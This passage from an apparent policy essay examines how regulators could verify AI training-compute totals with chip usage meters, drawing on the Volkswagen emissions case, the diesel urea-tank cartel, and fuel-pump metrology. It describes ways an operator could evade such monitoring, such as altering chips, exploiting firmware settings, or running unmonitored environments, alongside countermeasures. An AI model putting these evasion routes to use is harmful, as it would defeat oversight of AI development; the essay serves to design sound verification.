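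Former executives have also paid little of the company's €33 billion bill. In 2021 Volkswagen agreed a settlement of about €288 million, less than 1% of that bill, with former executives and their insurers. Winterkorn was to pay €11.2 million and Stadler €4.1 million. The settlement is in doubt because a court in Celle ruled in October 2026 that the shareholders' approval of Stadler's part was invalid, finding that Volkswagen had told them too little about his assets.

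A large fine on an AI developer might therefore have little effect on the person who decides how its meter counts usage. A regulator could require a named executive to sign the usage total and accept personal liability for knowingly signing a false one. The executive would then have a strong reason to ask how the engineers calculated the total.

### How carmakers shared the risk

Firms can also lower the expected penalty by breaking a rule together. In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for colluding on diesel emission technology from June 2009 to October 2014. According to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021), the companies' engineers held frequent technical meetings and agreed on the sizes of urea tanks. Daimler, the maker of Mercedes cars, also took part but paid nothing because it had reported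 the cartel.

The Commission's finding was fairly narrow. Its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said in EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* that the companies had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. Alé-Chilet and colleagues go further, using road tests and engineering estimates to calculate that the average European diesel with a urea system had a 16-litre tank and needed one 13 litres larger to meet the NOx limit on the road. They found no evidence that the carmakers explicitly agreed to use defeat devices, but argue that by agreeing on small tanks they in effect agreed not to comply.

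A smaller tank left more room in the boot and cost less, at about €42 a litre. A carmaker that cheated alone would have had this advantage over its rivals, but the three companies chose to coordinate and share it. The economists infer that coordination must have reduced the penalties the companies expected by at least as much as the profit they gave up, between €69 million and €345 million in total.

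They suggest three ways in which this could have happened:

- When the public learns that several firms have cheated, each loses fewer customers to the others. In simulations, this reduced the damage to each firm's reputation by 22% to 43%.
- A rival that is cheating too has less reason to report anyone. Between 25% and 47% of a lone cheat's extra profit would have come from the other two companies.
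- A regulator may compare firms with one another. One carmaker with tiny tanks would have looked suspicious, but three did not.

The estimate assumes that the carmakers weighed profits against penalties in roughly this way, and a single case can't show which of the three effects mattered most. The study also reports the Commission's fine as €2.7 billion and concludes that this was enough to make up for the social cost of the collusion, which it estimates at €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion. The Commission actually imposed €875 million, which is less than even the lower estimate.

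AI developers could get a similar benefit without secret meetings. If each deducted recomputation in the same generous way, no company's total would stand out, and a regulator might hesitate to declare the whole industry in breach. The economists propose several remedies that would carry over to chips. Fines could rise with the number of firms involved if a conspiracy is proven, the first firm to report could receive leniency, and inspectors could treat similar choices as a possible sign of coordination rather than as reassurance. Daimler's immunity shows that offering leniency can work, although its confession concerned a cartel, not its cars' emissions.

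### Penalties for a false computation figure

The EU's AI Act addresses false figures more directly than any other current AI law. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the Act, or if it gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A developer that hid a training run above 10^25 FLOP could therefore be liable both for failing to notify the Commission and for giving a false answer when asked.

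For a company with annual revenue of $400 billion, roughly that of Google's parent Alphabet in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of an infringement, so a false figure alone would probably lead to a far smaller fine. The 30% margin for honest estimates would also make it hard to prove negligence in a case close to the threshold. The Commission has had the power to impose fines only since August 2026, and no fine for a false computation figure is publicly known.

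Under the present rules, a developer may gain little from hiding a training run. One that already assesses risks and reports incidents for one model above the threshold would save little by concealing another. If a future law or treaty prohibited runs above a certain size, a developer that hid one could gain the full value of the model, and the same fine would deter much less.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it does not require them to report how much computation they used. A developer that understated its total to stay below 10^26 operations would break the law indirectly, by failing to publish the documents required above that level. New York's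 RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Such penalties could do very little to deter a company of Google's size, since cheating that saved $5 million would be profitable even if the state was certain to find out.

Outside audits are also largely optional. California requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, but does not require it to hire an auditor. The EU's AI Office can send in its own experts, but the AI Act does not require developers to have an independent auditor confirm how much computation they used.

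That leaves employees as one of the most likely sources of evidence. California's act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who writes the firmware for a chip's counter might not qualify, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they also protect the staff of contractors and suppliers. This would matter in a case like Volkswagen's, where employees of Bosch, a supplier, knew the code. It is less clear how much those rules would protect a chip designer in California.

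### The example of the fuel pump

A regulator can rely on an instrument even when its owner would profit from a false reading, as fuel pumps show. A petrol station would earn more if its pumps overstated the volume, so *legal metrology*, the regulation of measuring instruments used in trade, gives other parties control over the parts that matter.

The pump's manufacturer first submits the design to an approved body for testing, known as *type approval*. An inspector or authorised technician then checks each pump and seals the parts that adjust its reading. Inspectors return later, often unannounced. In the United States, they typically draw five gallons of fuel into a calibrated can and compare the volume with the pump's display. A pump already in use fails if the error is more than six cubic inches, or about 0.5%.

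Electricity meters follow similar rules, but there are too many in people's homes to test them all repeatedly. Germany, for example, lets companies test a random sample from a batch of meters, and if the sample passes, the whole batch can stay in use. EU law requires the software in such instruments to be identifiable and secured, and the instruments to keep evidence of any interference.

In 1998 prosecutors in Los Angeles accused four men of fitting petrol pumps with computer chips that overstated the amount of fuel sold. The chips gave the right reading at five and ten gallons, the quantities inspectors normally used. Customers had complained that they were paying for more petrol than their tanks could hold.

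Drivers complain when a petrol pump cheats them, but a chip meter would lack that last safeguard because no customer loses money when a developer's meter counts too few operations. A petrol station also buys its pumps from another company, while a developer like Google would design its own meter. A regulator would therefore need to do more of the work than it does with pumps.

### Taking roles away from the operator

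The table lists five roles that someone other than the operator could fill, with the nearest equivalent for a fuel pump.

| Role given to an outside party | Equivalent for a fuel pump | False total it would prevent | False total still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the meter's design | Type approval | Undercounting built into the approved circuits or code, including excessive exceptions | Chips or firmware that differ from the approved design |
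| Reviewing a published design | None | Errors that the approving body missed | Chips that differ from the published design |
| Examining randomly chosen chips | Checks on new pumps | Circuits altered after approval | Firmware changed after the examination |
| Keeping the keys and reference values | The seal | Unapproved firmware, or reports that no genuine chip produced | Mistakes in the approved firmware |
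| Choosing the auditor and the tests | Unannounced inspection | A meter that is accurate only when the operator expects a test; unjustified deductions | Work on chips that the auditor doesn't know about |

Approval would have to cover the firmware's settings as well as its code. If the hash leaves out the settings, an operator can alter the program's behaviour while the hash still matches. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes this problem in existing products. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design for private AI processing and emphasised that settings can change how a program behaves.

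Publishing the design would let competitors, academics and other governments look for mistakes. Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle to relying on secure chips for AI governance is that hardware is hard to audit, but notes that commercial products such as Chromebooks have begun to use security chips with open designs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing only the part of an AI chip that does the monitoring.

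### How many chips to take apart

Physical examination is expensive, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the complexity of modern chips makes hidden changes harder to find. But an examiner would not need to check many chips, because an operator would have to alter a large number of them. In the example run on 10,000 chips, at least 355 would have to report nothing to bring the total below 10^25 FLOP. If each altered chip hid only part of its work, the operator would have to alter more.

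An examiner who picked 83 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 355 altered chips. If the examination recognised an altered chip only half the time, the examiner would need about 170 chips for the same chance of finding one. At $30,000 a chip, destroying 83 would cost about $2.5 million, less than 1% of the $300 million cost of all 10,000.

Dividing the roles also clearly affects deterrence. A €1 billion penalty would outweigh any gain below €950 million if the chance of discovery were 95%, but only gains below €20 million if it were 2%. However, the sample has to be random, and the examiner has to choose it from a complete list of chips.

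### Who should hold the keys

Gloria Z finds the origin of chip keys the hardest part of today's arrangements to accept. Anyone who can certify a key can produce valid reports with any content they choose, without having a chip. Relying on these reports currently means trusting AMD, Intel or Nvidia. For TPUs it would mean trusting Google, so certification is one of the most important roles to move to another party.

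One option is a *physical unclonable function*, a circuit that derives its key from tiny manufacturing differences, so nobody has to copy a key onto the chip. The regulator would still need a representative in the factory to record the public keys of genuine chips. Otherwise, the operator could add its own keys to the list.

Several parties can share control over a chip's firmware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that a chip should accept an update only if a minimum number of parties have signed it. Suppose the operator, the regulator, two independent laboratories and a foreign regulator each hold a key, and any three must sign. The operator could not install rigged metering firmware by itself, and the regulator could not secretly install surveillance software. Urgent security fixes would also need three signatures, which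 would delay them.

Petrie and colleagues would also require each chip to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or stop working. A milder rule might be enough for a meter. The verifier could reject totals from outdated firmware, and the operator would have to account for those chips another way.

### Auditors the operator does not choose

An auditor who depends on the audited firm for future work has a reason not to find problems. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

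A regulator could similarly assign auditors to chip operators and pay the auditors from an industry levy. Far fewer people understand AI chips than can measure emissions, and many chip specialists work for the companies concerned or hope to. Rules on staff moving between auditors and operators would help, as would employing some specialists permanently at the regulator.

The auditor would choose when to test the meter and which workloads to use, so that the tests would be less predictable than the five-gallon test. The auditor could also check the operator's deductions for recomputation against the training code. The auditor's role is the most useful one for stopping an operator from interpreting the counting rules in its own favour, which no seal or signature can prevent.

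None of these roles by itself would reveal a chip missing from the operator's list. Gloria Z counts this among the problems without a settled solution. An attestation covers only one protected environment on a machine, and the operator could run a second, unmonitored one beside it. A meter that counted all of a chip's work would include work done in the second environment, but it wouldn't reveal an undeclared chip. To find one, the verifier would still need manufacturing records and a physical count.

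### Operators' objections

Operators could reasonably object to the cost. Besides the price of the extra hardware, O'Gara and colleagues point to false alarms from tamper detectors. If each chip's enclosure had a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm each month, a cluster of 10,000 chips would average one a month. An alarm that permanently disabled a chip could interrupt a training run worth many millions of dollars.

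A meter could avoid this with a seal that only reveals tampering, since training could continue until an inspector checked the seal. The regulator could also exempt smaller clusters and gaming chips, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, so that only a few large operators would bear the cost. Companies may develop some of the technology anyway. Apple, Google and others are building services that let customers confirm that nobody can read their data, and Gloria Z hopes that AI regulators can build on this work. She also warns that such companies have little commercial reason to protect their systems against the most determined attackers. A regulator would have to pay for that protection or require it.

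Trade secrets are a more difficult objection, because the approving body would need to see parts of the chip's layout and firmware. The usage report can be very brief, since the regulator needs only a total, not the model or its data. Petrie and colleagues would let the chip's owner review everything before it leaves the building, so the device could not send out secrets unnoticed. The regulator would then have to treat a withheld report as a breach, because otherwise an operator could use the review to suppress an inconvenient total. Physical examination would still expose valuable details to the examiner. Confidentiality agreements and doing the examination in the operator's secure rooms would reduce this risk but not remove it.

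Operators also have reason to fear that the meter would create new security weaknesses. Publishing its design could help attackers find flaws, and researchers have shown that detailed performance counters can leak secrets from the programs running on a chip. A monthly total would reveal much less than a reading every millisecond, and a separate metering circuit would give attackers fewer ways into the rest of the chip. A regulator that held keys for every operator's chips would be a target for spies, which is another reason to divide the keys among several parties.

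O'Gara and colleagues discuss the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s so that government agencies could listen to encrypted calls. Concerns about privacy and technical flaws kept it from wide use. A usage meter would be far less intrusive, but operators and the public would want proof that it could only count. An open design and shared control of updates would provide some of that proof, and a regulator would want the same measures in order to trust the operator.
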